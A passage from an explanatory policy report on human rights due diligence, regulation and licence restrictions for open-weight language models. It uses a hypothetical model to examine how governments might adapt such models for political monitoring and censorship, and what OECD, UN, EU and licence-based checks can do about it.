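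Experts might disagree if the ministry had asked for help with something else, such as translating emergency calls, and later used the adapted model against protesters. The provider would then resemble Company X in the academic variant if it had checked the request and limited its work to translation. But it could not claim that a ministry known for arresting critics had seemed safe.

### One release in six steps

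The OECD's due diligence process has six steps, which overlap and repeat. Suppose the provider is preparing Heron 2, which will handle several new languages, including Uyghur.

1. The provider puts its commitments into policy. Its most senior managers approve a public statement that the company will not build tools for political content control. They name an executive who can delay a release, and require that person to review any request for custom work from the police, an interior ministry or a firm that sells to them. Employees get a protected way to raise concerns.

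2. It identifies and assesses the risks. A product launch is one of the moments at which the Guiding Principles call for a new assessment. OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) advises companies to consider every right their products could affect, and then to concentrate on the most serious, widespread or lasting harm. The provider reads incident reports and consults Uyghur organisations, or independent experts if direct contact would put people in danger. It also tests how well Heron 2 sorts posts by political attitude in each language. The output is a risk register, in which one entry might read: "Monitoring of Uyghur posts. Very severe, because lost years in detention cannot be restored. Likely, given state-funded research. Accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, and no rival open model exceeds 65%." (The figures are invented.)

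3. It acts on the findings. The executive signs a release decision that records each option, such as postponing Uyghur, removing ready-made political labels or refusing custom work for security agencies, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The OECD advises companies to weigh a precaution against the risks it creates and the benefits it gives up, so the decision has to consider what Uyghur speakers would lose. A response plan states who will investigate a report of repressive use, and what finding would make the company drop a hosted customer or postpone the next version.

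4. It tracks the results. The provider can count the reports it receives and measure how long it takes to answer them. It can search hosting platforms for derivatives that modifiers advertise for finding critics, and ask the groups it consulted what they have seen. The output is a dated review and an updated register, both finished before work on Heron 3 is far advanced.

5. It tells the public what it has done. The model card and a yearly report describe the main risks, how the provider ranked them, what it did and what it cannot know. Under Principle 21, these reports should not endanger the people affected. The provider therefore leaves out the names of exiles it consulted and any scores that would help a ministry choose a model for monitoring.

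6. It helps to repair harm that it has caused or contributed to. The output is a complaints channel in the relevant languages, with a budget and a person authorised to spend it. The OECD lists restoring people's former situation, compensation, medical or legal help, apologies and guarantees that the harm will not recur. If a label in the model helped the police to find a critic, the provider could withdraw the label, pay for a lawyer and acknowledge publicly what happened. People whom the dashboard flags will seldom know which model it uses, so an empty complaints inbox proves very little.

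Both standards adjust the expected effort to a company's size and the severity of the harm, so a three-person start-up could fit the register and the release decision on two pages. It would still have to address the question about Uyghur, because a small company's model can do as much harm as a large one's.

### Leverage over someone else's copy

The OECD's list of the usual ways to influence a business partner includes contract terms, the promise of future orders, training, talks with its managers and the threat of ending the relationship. After selling a system, a company can also withhold services that the system needs to run, such as customer support, updates or servers.

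These methods give Heron's provider little influence over a ministry that has no contract with it and needs nothing more from it. The OECD accepts that enforcing licence terms may be difficult when anyone can download the system. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that has no leverage and cannot gain any should consider ending the relationship, but doing so would change nothing in this case.

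The OECD says in its commentary that when a company can no longer monitor or influence a product after a sale, efforts to find and prevent harm may be particularly important before and at the point of sale. The provider of an open model gives up its leverage when it uploads the model, so the upload is the equivalent moment. The provider also chose this form of release, and it would be strange if that choice reduced what it had to do beforehand.

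After release, the provider may have more influence over the contractor than over the ministry, because the contractor may rent servers, sell in several countries and want technical support for its other products. The provider can refuse to host those products, explain publicly why, and warn the hosting platforms and cloud companies that deal with the contractor. It can also ask its own government to raise the matter with the ministry's government.

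Providers could increase this influence by acting together. The OECD suggests concentrating on "control points", where a few companies in a supply chain deal with very many others, and gives foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) as an example. The leading open-weight providers and the hosting platforms both fit this description. They could keep a shared list of contractors that sell political monitoring tools, refuse to host those contractors or do custom work for them, and run the same tests for political sorting before each release. A contractor that loses one cloud supplier can move to another, but losing all the large ones would be expensive.

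Competitors that agree not to serve certain customers need legal advice, because competition law restricts such agreements. The OECD says that credible initiatives on responsible conduct typically do not break competition law. It advises companies to consult the competition authorities and to be open about what they are doing, though openness does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Membership may be a larger obstacle, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are unlikely to join in naming firms that supply the Chinese police. An arrangement without Alibaba would leave out Qwen, the family of models that modifiers use most.

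### When the provider's own government demands censorship

Some providers' own governments demand political content control. Under Principle 23, a company should obey the law and respect internationally recognised rights wherever it operates. If it cannot fully do both, it should respect the rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show that it tried. The OECD more plainly makes obeying domestic law a company's first obligation. The company should follow the OECD's Guidelines as far as it can without breaking that law, so the OECD does not ask DeepSeek or Alibaba to defy the Chinese regulator.

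However, local law does not make the censorship compatible with human rights, and a company should still use whatever freedom the law leaves it. China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so a provider could do as much of the political blocking as possible with filters on its Chinese service, and publish weights that it has not trained to refuse political questions. The rules on training text would still limit the model in some ways, and the provider could tell modifiers abroad about these limits if the law allows. CEIAS found wide differences between Chinese companies' models, which suggests that companies under the same rules have some choice.

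The OECD advises companies in this position to state their commitment to human rights clearly and widely, negotiate over it before deployment and encourage the government to meet its own obligations. They should avoid contributing to the unjust prosecution of human rights defenders or the use of AI to repress peaceful protest, and consider staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights. A foreign company deciding whether to enter a market can follow this advice, but a company founded in Hangzhou can't easily leave China, and its managers may face punishment if they criticise censorship in public. Neither standard covers how much personal danger a company should ask its staff to accept.

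A company has a weaker excuse when it does more than the law requires. Huawei and Zhejiang University published DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model with extra political limits that other companies can build on. The Measures do not require anyone to publish such a model. The release helps Chinese companies meet a real legal duty, but it also makes the limits easier to adopt. Unless the authorities pressed them to publish it, Huawei and the university can't claim they were just obeying the law.

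A government may also order a provider to help it identify critics. The provider can ask for the order in writing, with its legal basis, and do no more than the order requires. It should not volunteer engineers or custom training. It can challenge the order where the courts are independent enough, and tell the public about it where that is lawful.

If a provider helps to identify people who may face torture or other gross abuses, it also needs to consider the law outside its own country. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever they operate. According to the United Nations commentary, this is because victims may bring civil claims in other countries, some countries can prosecute companies for international crimes, and directors and employees may be personally liable.

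## Who checks whether providers carry out due diligence

The Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines have no inspectors. A provider could skip all six steps, upload Heron 2 and face no fine under either standard. Whether it carries out due diligence depends on its own managers, on outsiders who learn enough to complain, and on the few laws that make part of it compulsory.

### What providers publish

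Outsiders have little information with which to check whether providers carry out due diligence. Few companies had published a full human rights assessment of an AI product before BSR, a non-profit consultancy, released *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). BSR cites Microsoft's assessment of its cloud and AI business as a published example. BSR had also assessed several generative AI products without making the results public. A company that publishes nothing may therefore have assessed its model, but the people the model could harm can't tell whether it did, or how well.

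Meta has a longer public record than most. It adopted a human rights policy in 2021 and began publishing annual human rights reports in 2022, though much of this work concerns its social networks and messaging services. For Llama, BSR points to Meta's Responsible Use Guide, which advises developers on building with the model. Google publicly commits to the Guiding Principles, and BSR cites the model card for Google's open Gemma models as an example of the documentation it wants. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results. This was a serious attempt to assess a release in advance, but it addressed different harms from political monitoring.

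Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek usually release their weights with a model card or technical paper that describes the model's design, training and test scores. These documents help a modifier choose a model, but they can't replace a human rights assessment.

Of BSR's seven recommendations to developers of foundation models, the most relevant here is about access. Developers should study likely downstream uses before deciding how widely to release a model, and might release it in phases or screen the companies that want it. BSR also recommends a model card that lists known risks, and guidance for companies that build on the model. Providers could make following that guidance a condition of use. BSR wants providers to keep in touch with these companies because fixing some problems in finished products requires changing the model.

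As described earlier, a surveillance contractor can pass screening more easily than a Uyghur teacher in exile. BSR's recommendations are a more useful standard because an outsider can check whether a model card mentions political monitoring and whether the provider gave reasons for its release decision.

BSR also rejects an excuse that providers might use. Under the Guiding Principles, a product's benefits do not cancel a company's responsibility to address its risks, so Heron 2's value to Uyghur schoolchildren would not justify ignoring what the police could do with it. (Google and Meta are members of BSR, which also carries out such assessments, so it has some interest in recommending more of them.)

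### Complaints to a National Contact Point

Every government that adheres to the OECD Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point to promote the Guidelines and handle complaints. The network covers 52 countries, according to a summary of the *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026). People or organisations from any country can complain about a company that operates in or from the contact point's country, as the OECD's *2024 National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* (2025) explains. A Tibetan group in India could therefore complain in Paris about a French provider. China has no contact point, but the group could complain in Berlin about Alibaba's business in Germany.

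The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers mediation, which either side can refuse. The process ends with a public statement. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, urges contact points to include recommendations and a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines, which suggests that complainants cannot count on either.

A contact point cannot fine a company, award compensation or stop a release. It can't even make a company attend, as Ireland's National Contact Point points out in its *Final Statement* on a complaint against the shopping platform Temu. In that case, the two sides reached an agreement outside the process and the complainant withdrew.

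A Canadian case shows how little a complaint about surveillance can achieve. In December 2024, Justice for Iran and Justice Beyond Borders complained about Genetec, a Montreal company with customers in more than 150 countries. Its Security Center platform combines video surveillance, building access control and automatic licence plate reading. According to Canada's National Contact Point (2025), the two organisations alleged that local partners were selling the platform in Iran and that government bodies could get it through these partners. Justice for Iran argued that a company working in such a country cannot avoid responsibility by selling indirectly, and that its due diligence must also cover its distributors.

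The contact point published its final statement less than five months later. It decided that the alleged ongoing sales did not warrant further consideration and declined to offer mediation. But it recommended that Genetec consider putting its human rights commitment into a single public document, and encouraged the company to publish more about its due diligence. Canada's National Contact Point (2026) repeated both points in a follow-up statement the next March.

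The process can achieve more when a company takes part and the facts are clear. After the 2021 military coup in Myanmar, the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor sold its network there to a Lebanese investment company for $105 million. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit, complained on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society organisations that the sale had put customers at risk. According to the legal blog Eye on ESG, Telenor accepted mediation and paid for an independent study of surveillance risks, but the talks broke down.

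In December 2025, Norway's contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity of the risks. Telenor should have started a new assessment when it became clear that the authorities would require a majority local owner linked to the junta. The contact point also criticised the sale contract for not requiring the buyer to adopt suitable human rights policies. It expects Telenor to help design and fund a scheme to protect people whose data trails put them in danger. Telenor has said only that it will continue to explore how such a scheme could work.

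A provider that learns about repression and releases its next model without a new assessment makes a mistake similar to Telenor's. But Telenor had chosen its buyer, signed a contract and held data about some 18 million subscribers. A complaint about Heron would first have to show that the ministry was using Heron, and the evidence would be on the ministry's server.

### The EU due diligence directive

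The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, will make due diligence a legal duty for some very large companies. Member states have to write its rules into national law. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened and delayed the rules before any company had to comply.

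An EU company now falls under the directive only if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. A non-EU company needs a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU, regardless of its number of employees. Both kinds of company must meet these conditions two years in a row. Member states must pass laws implementing the directive by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. Companies must report on their due diligence for financial years starting in 2030 or later.

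Meta and Google are well above the directive's turnover threshold. Whether Alibaba exceeds it depends on the whole group's sales in the EU, including those from its shopping sites. Mistral is well below the employee threshold. Free downloads add nothing to turnover, so a company could supply the most widely used model in Europe and still fall outside the directive. A separate rule covers companies that earn large royalties from licences, but it is meant for franchises whose members share a brand and business methods, so it doesn't fit an ordinary model licence.

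The directive does not generally cover a customer's use of a product. A company has to examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Once a product leaves the company, that chain includes only partners who distribute, transport or store it for the company. A hosting platform that distributes Heron for the provider might qualify, but a ministry that runs Heron does not. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* had argued that companies should have to consider harmful end uses, such as surveillance, before dealing with high-risk clients. The 2026 amendments left the narrow definition of the chain unchanged.

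Due diligence might also cover downstream harms as part of the company's own operations. In advice to technology companies written before the amendments were final, BSR argues that these operations include how a company designs its AI systems, and sales of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution. A provider clearly does train and publish its model itself, but there would be little point in limiting the chain of activities so carefully if every harm from a product counted as a harm from designing it. BSR's reading is therefore most convincing for a provider that builds a tool for a known ministry to find dissidents, and least convincing for one that publishes a general-purpose model.

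The directive also protects some rights more directly than others. Its annex lists privacy and personal liberty by name. The directive covers freedom of expression only through the annex's reference to the Covenant, and only if a company is capable of abusing that right, the abuse directly harms the interest the right protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. A case about monitoring would therefore be easier to bring than one about deleted posts.

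National authorities will supervise companies and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Victims are in a weaker position than under the 2024 text. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* notes that the amendments removed the EU-wide rule on when a company must pay for damage, so victims will have to seek compensation under each country's own law. If that law makes the company liable, victims have a right to full compensation.

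### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies to companies of any size that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by free download and from outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If Heron has seven billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, its training took roughly 6.3 × 10²³ operations, so the Act covers it.

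| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

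To qualify as open source, a model needs a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT licences qualify, but Meta's Llama licence does not under the Commission's guidelines, because it requires companies with very large numbers of users to get separate permission.

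The exemption removes the duty that would do most to expose political limits built into a model. Providers without the exemption must give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' "capabilities and limitations", which could reasonably include a refusal to discuss Taiwan. A French firm that adapts a model released under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek's R1 was, has no right to that information unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, the base model for R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of that. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are great enough.

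A modifier takes on a provider's duties if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. For Heron, that would be 2.1 × 10²³ operations. One pass of fine-tuning on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁸, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. China Unicom used about as many examples to change how R1 handled politics. Someone could therefore train a model to refuse political questions without becoming its provider under this test. Even a modifier above the threshold has duties only for its own changes.

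A modifier or contractor can also acquire duties by changing a system's purpose. If it turns Heron into a tool that police in an EU country use to profile suspects, it may become the provider of a "high-risk" system, which is subject to separate, stricter rules. Heron's original provider would not acquire those duties just because someone else made the change.

None of the Act's duties expressly covers political censorship outside the EU. A ministry abroad falls within the Act only if it uses a system's output in the EU. The operators of the Qianyue tool might have met that condition if they really sent findings to the Chinese embassy in Germany, although the Act exempts systems used only for national security. In any case, the tool's operators and makers would be responsible, not Meta as Llama's provider.

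The rules on systemic risk also focus on the EU. Providers have to assess risks "at Union level", and a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. Reportable incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but a ministry outside the EU has no duties under those laws. Reportable incidents also include deaths and serious harm to health, so a provider might have to report a critic's death in custody if it could trace the arrest to its model. A voluntary code of practice requires signatories always to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also have to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights. Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

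The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, though this would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

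### The UN human rights office's proposals for governments

The UN human rights office wants governments to go further. Its report of 18 June 2026, submitted to the Human Rights Council, mainly concerns what states must do about AI. According to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, governments should assess AI systems for harm to human rights throughout the systems' lives, and refrain from using them where they cannot effectively reduce the risks, for example in law enforcement. They should also remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy.

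The recommendations on companies are closer to what EU law lacks. States should regulate everyone who helps build or supply AI, including developers, and require independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In higher-risk settings, supervisors should be able to investigate companies and enforce the rules. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since called voluntary self-regulation by leading AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Rights Chief Calls For Tighter AI Rules To Avoid 'existential Risks'* (2026).

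The report's recommendations are not binding, and a government that uses Heron to find its critics is unlikely to set up an independent body to stop itself. Enforcement therefore depends on the provider's home country, which could require an assessment before release and let a regulator inspect that assessment. Auditing the system "in real use" would be much harder for an open model, because a foreign government can run it on computers that neither the provider nor its home regulator can access.

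### Repressive governments and small developers

OECD Watch calls the OECD's 2026 guidance on AI useful, but complains that it does not address states as users, and potential "mis-users", of AI. It also wanted a proper list of the harms AI can do, with examples. The criticism about states is a little too strong, because the OECD does tell companies to avoid contributing to the repression of peaceful protest. But its main example of a harmful surveillance customer is a warehouse that dismisses union organisers. A provider deciding how to deal with an interior ministry has to reason by analogy from that example, although a ministry, unlike a warehouse, can make its own conduct legal, keep it secret and order a local supplier to help.

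The opposite concern is that detailed duties will overwhelm small developers. The EU raised its thresholds partly because a report on European competitiveness had called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". BSR favours more due diligence but observes that many companies that adapt or deploy models are small and lack the money and skills for a full programme. If every start-up needed lawyers and auditors before uploading a model, the largest companies would probably publish most of the open models that remained.

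This justifies keeping the paperwork short, but not exempting small providers entirely. The EU also justified its thresholds by arguing that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains and the greatest impact on human rights. That makes sense for a clothing company with thousands of suppliers, but an open-weight provider has little influence over downloaded copies however many people it employs, and a small team's model can spread as widely as a large company's. A better threshold for open models would combine how widely people use a model with how much it adds to known repressive uses. The first good Uyghur model would then need an assessment, while a student's fine-tuned recipe assistant would not. The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether the directive needs special rules for high-risk sectors, and could consider such a threshold then.

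### One provider and every check

Suppose a French company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million published Heron under Apache 2.0. A newspaper proves that an interior ministry outside the EU uses Heron to find critics. The provider never assessed that risk and ignores the story. The last column shows what would happen to a French provider with 20,000 employees, a turnover of €10 billion and a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

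| Check | Heron's provider | The larger provider |
|---|---|---|
| Public scrutiny | Bad press, perhaps lost customers and staff | The same, with more attention from investors |
| Complaint to France's National Contact Point | A public statement, possibly with recommendations, but no fine | The same |
| EU due diligence directive | Nothing, because the company is too small | From July 2029, possibly a fine for its own design and release decisions, if regulators accept BSR's reading |
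| EU AI Act | A fine if it has no copyright policy or training summary, but none for the ministry's use | Also a fine if it fails to assess systemic risks within the EU, but no express duty about the ministry |
| UN human rights office's report | Nothing unless France passes a new law | The same |

If Heron's provider had trained the model for the ministry under contract, a complaint to the contact point would be much stronger, because the provider would have known its customer and the model's purpose. The contract would also make a fine under the directive more likely for the larger provider. The smaller provider would still be outside the directive, and under these checks it could be fined only for missing paperwork on copyright and training data.

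## Licences that forbid repressive uses and their enforcement

None of those checks directly forbids the ministry's use of Heron. A provider can forbid it by adding an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, to the licence for the weights. Anyone who breaks the policy risks losing permission to use the model, and the provider can in principle sue. The ban helps only if it covers what the ministry does, it binds the ministry or its contractor, and a court will enforce it.

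### What the current terms forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) lists more than two dozen forbidden uses but doesn't mention surveillance or censorship. The closest clause forbids collecting or inferring "private or sensitive information about individuals" without a right to do so under applicable law. A dashboard that infers people's political attitudes from their posts could break that clause, unless the law gives the ministry the right. The policy also bans espionage and military uses, but it lists them as examples of activities that risk death or bodily harm, so a contractor could argue that the ban doesn't cover labelling posts because labelling injures nobody. The bans on harassment and fake online engagement apply more clearly to the fake accounts in China's "cyber special operations" than to reading and sorting posts.

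Llama's policy also forbids violating "the law or others' rights", and a dissident's lawyer might argue that the phrase covers human rights. The examples under that heading are mostly crimes and private wrongs, such as harassment and practising a profession without a licence, so a court could easily read the phrase more narrowly.

The clearest ban on monitoring is in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which applies only to Gemma models before version 4. It forbids "tracking or monitoring people without their consent" and makes no exception for monitoring that local law allows. The people on the ministry's list have not consented. A contractor might still argue that a one-word label isn't content in the policy's sense, because the clause appears among examples of generating harmful content. The policy also doesn't mention censorship, so a platform that used an older Gemma model to delete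 posts accusing tax officials of bribery, without tracking who wrote them, might well comply.

OpenAI asks much less of people who download its open models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. That policy, titled *USAGE POLICY*, is two sentences long and requires only that users "comply with all applicable law". For OpenAI's own products, the *Usage policies* of October 2025 forbid far more, including automating high-stakes decisions in law enforcement, migration or national security without human review. A contractor that built a dashboard on ChatGPT could therefore break rules that would not apply if it ran gpt-oss on its own server. The difference roughly matches what OpenAI can enforce, since it can close the ChatGPT account but cannot see the contractor's server.

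Alibaba's Qwen models and Mistral's models mostly come without bans on particular uses, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025). DeepSeek attached such bans to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Mistral lists forbidden uses in the terms for its own services (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*), but it published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0 with no such list.

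Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to use a model but forbid certain harmful uses. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that builds such a licence from 10 compulsory bans and 15 optional ones. One of the compulsory bans forbids use for the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes". This would rule out the interior ministry's dashboard even if local law allowed it, but it would also stop an honest police force from using the model to translate witness statements. Another clause forbids inferring further personal information about people without their informed consent.

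RAIL also comes closest to a rule against deleting posts without telling their authors. A compulsory clause on its website forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, unless the user discloses the effect and offers an appeal. A platform that let Heron delete posts without notice might break this clause, if the freedom to post is a legal right under local law. The platform could avoid this by having an employee approve each deletion.

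| Model or licence | Monitoring | Censorship | Duty to pass bans on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Not named, but some handling of personal data banned | Not named | Must supply a copy of the licence |
| Gemma before version 4 | Banned without consent | Not named | Must put the bans in any new agreement |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | No ban | No ban | None |
| gpt-oss | Only if unlawful | Only if unlawful | None in the usage policy |
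| Qwen under Apache 2.0 | No ban | No ban | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | No ban | No ban | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Apache 2.0) | No ban | No ban | None |
| RAIL, as built by the website | Banned for law enforcement, and military surveillance can be added | Not named, but some automated decisions banned | Usually required |

Most policies focus on what a model writes, so they are poorly suited to restricting its use for monitoring. Klyman notes that bans on types of content generally apply to producing it, and that models will still classify such content if asked. A ban on harassment forbids an operator from having Heron write threats to a critic, but probably not from using Heron to find the critic.

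### Bans that depend on local law

A ban on unlawful use gives little protection against a government that can change the law. If a statute authorises the interior ministry to monitor "harmful information", the ministry has the legal right that Llama's clause on personal data requires. The ministry also complies with gpt-oss's usage policy, as long as no other applicable law forbids the monitoring.

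Such a clause can even favour censorship. A company in China that built a public chatbot on gpt-oss and let it discuss the Tiananmen massacre freely would break the Interim Measures and therefore OpenAI's usage policy. A competitor that trained the same model to refuse would comply with both. This follows from the policy's wording, though OpenAI surely didn't intend it and would be unlikely to act on it.

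The phrase "applicable law" might include international law, which one optional RAIL clause names. Including it would help against a ministry whose country has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, since the ministry can follow its own country's statutes and still violate Article 19. It would help less against a contractor, because the treaty places its duties on states.

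A provider could instead directly forbid suppressing, steering or monitoring expression that Article 19 protects, even where local law permits this. The provider would then have to judge hard cases, such as a temporary restriction on rumours during a riot. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) also expect American courts to be more sceptical of vague bans than of specific ones. A narrower clause might forbid building or running a system that ranks people by political opinion for a public authority. It would miss much censorship, but a contractor would have less room to dispute whether it applied.

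### How common the bans are

Klyman split the policies of 30 developers, as they stood in April 2024, into separate bans and merged those with nearly identical wording, which left 127 kinds of forbidden use. All 30 banned unlawful content, and 26 banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned surveillance. Some of those bans were narrow; the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, singled out military surveillance.

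Nine developers banned what Klyman calls political content, which covers uses such as campaigning and lobbying. These bans restrict an opposition party drafting a leaflet more directly than a ministry monitoring that party. Baidu's and DeepSeek's terms of service went further and forbade content "subverting state power" or "undermining national unity". Klyman traces this language to China's safety rules for generative AI. An acceptable use policy can therefore itself be a way to control political content.

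Open-weight developers banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests that many open-weight developers copy standard lists, and that a ban they can't enforce is little burden to them. The comparison leaves out open-weight developers with no policy, so it overstates how restrictive open models are as a group.

McDuff and colleagues report that users of the website created 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. Every licence contained the law enforcement ban because the website required it, so its presence doesn't show what users wanted. Only 16% added the ban on military surveillance, while 25% added one on deceiving people. None of the 25 available clauses named censorship.

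The same researchers examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% used licences with behavioural bans and 61.5% used open-source ones. These must be shares of the licensed models, since fewer than 40% of all the models had a licence. Roughly 79,000 models therefore had such bans. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing. That may be true of the number of models with these bans, but their earlier study had put the share higher, at over 20%.

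### Passing a ban to the next user

The contractor took its copy of Heron from the modifier's page, so a licence's ban on repressive uses must still apply after the model has been redistributed at least once. Providers try to ensure this by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on the terms, and by declaring that using the model counts as accepting them.

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires anyone who shares Llama or a derivative to include a copy of the licence, which incorporates the acceptable use policy. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are stricter, requiring a distributor to include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in its own agreement with the next user and to tell that user about them. The terms define Gemma as Google's listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", and also cover models trained to imitate Gemma.

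These duties work only if everyone in the chain performs them. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. Even a provider's own page can lack a licence file. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, namton1727 told Google that a Gemma 4 page named its licence in its metadata but did not include the text. Apache 2.0 bans no uses, so that omission hid no restrictions, but when a licence does ban uses, a missing file may leave the next user unaware of the bans.

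The bans may go unenforced even when a modifier includes them in its own licence. Klyman cites an argument that RAIL licences don't oblige a modifier to enforce the bans against its users, and that the original developer cannot sue those users. In Heron's case, the contractor's agreement would be with the small firm that improved the model's handling of the national language, and that firm would have little reason to spend money on a lawsuit to enforce the bans.

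### Why providers are dropping use bans

In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence. These were the first Gemma models without Google's own list of forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and that the familiar licence lets them build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants. The trade article *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4* describes the change as a response to long-standing complaints about the old terms.

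Google had reserved the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use of Gemma that it reasonably believed broke the agreement, and to end the agreement after a breach. If Google had ended the agreement, a hospital that had built a product on Gemma would have had to stop using the model. Companies' lawyers tend to be cautious about such risks, and Klyman suggests that some developers leave out use bans because a customer's lawyers might recommend a model without them.

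Competition makes this reason stronger. A company can now choose among capable models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, OpenAI and Google released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The EU's AI Act adds another incentive by placing lighter duties on providers of open-source models.

McDuff and colleagues point out that the image model Stable Diffusion began with a licence that banned certain uses, switched to an open-source licence, and then returned to use bans. They see this as a sign that providers care about misuse but are unsure what such bans achieve, since nobody has standardised them or tested them in court.

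When a provider drops a ban from new releases, its older models stay under the old terms. A contractor that used an earlier Gemma to monitor people without their consent would break Google's terms, but it can avoid doing so by downloading Gemma 4, which is also the better model.

### ChatBIT

An unusually clear breach of Meta's terms came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to converse and answer questions on military subjects, and intended it to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Their paper did not establish that the military had deployed it.

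Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, and it played down the importance of a single, outdated model. Days later, Meta announced it was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, although its published policy banned military use. Meta could therefore waive the ban for governments it chose to support.

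ChatBIT was a military tool unrelated to public censorship, but it is a useful test of licence enforcement because the breach was easier to identify than usual. The researchers named both the model and the purpose in their own paper, and Meta's policy explicitly banned military use. Even so, Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use.

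Meta tried a milder form of enforcement in 2023, when it sent copyright complaints to get unofficial copies of the first Llama taken off the internet. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the complaints.

### Why a court might refuse to enforce the terms

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, begin with copyright. It is the natural way to bind later users because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, even someone who never agreed to the licence. But American copyright protects only what human authors create, and although a developer chooses the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

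Courts protect compiled programs even though, like model weights, they are long strings of numbers that nobody typed. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while training translates no such text. If a provider replied that its staff had carefully written and selected thousands of fine-tuning examples, Henderson and Lemley would treat this as guidance, like instructions to a commissioned artist. Their argument is persuasive for the raw model, but a little less so for a small adapter that a team trained entirely on examples it wrote.

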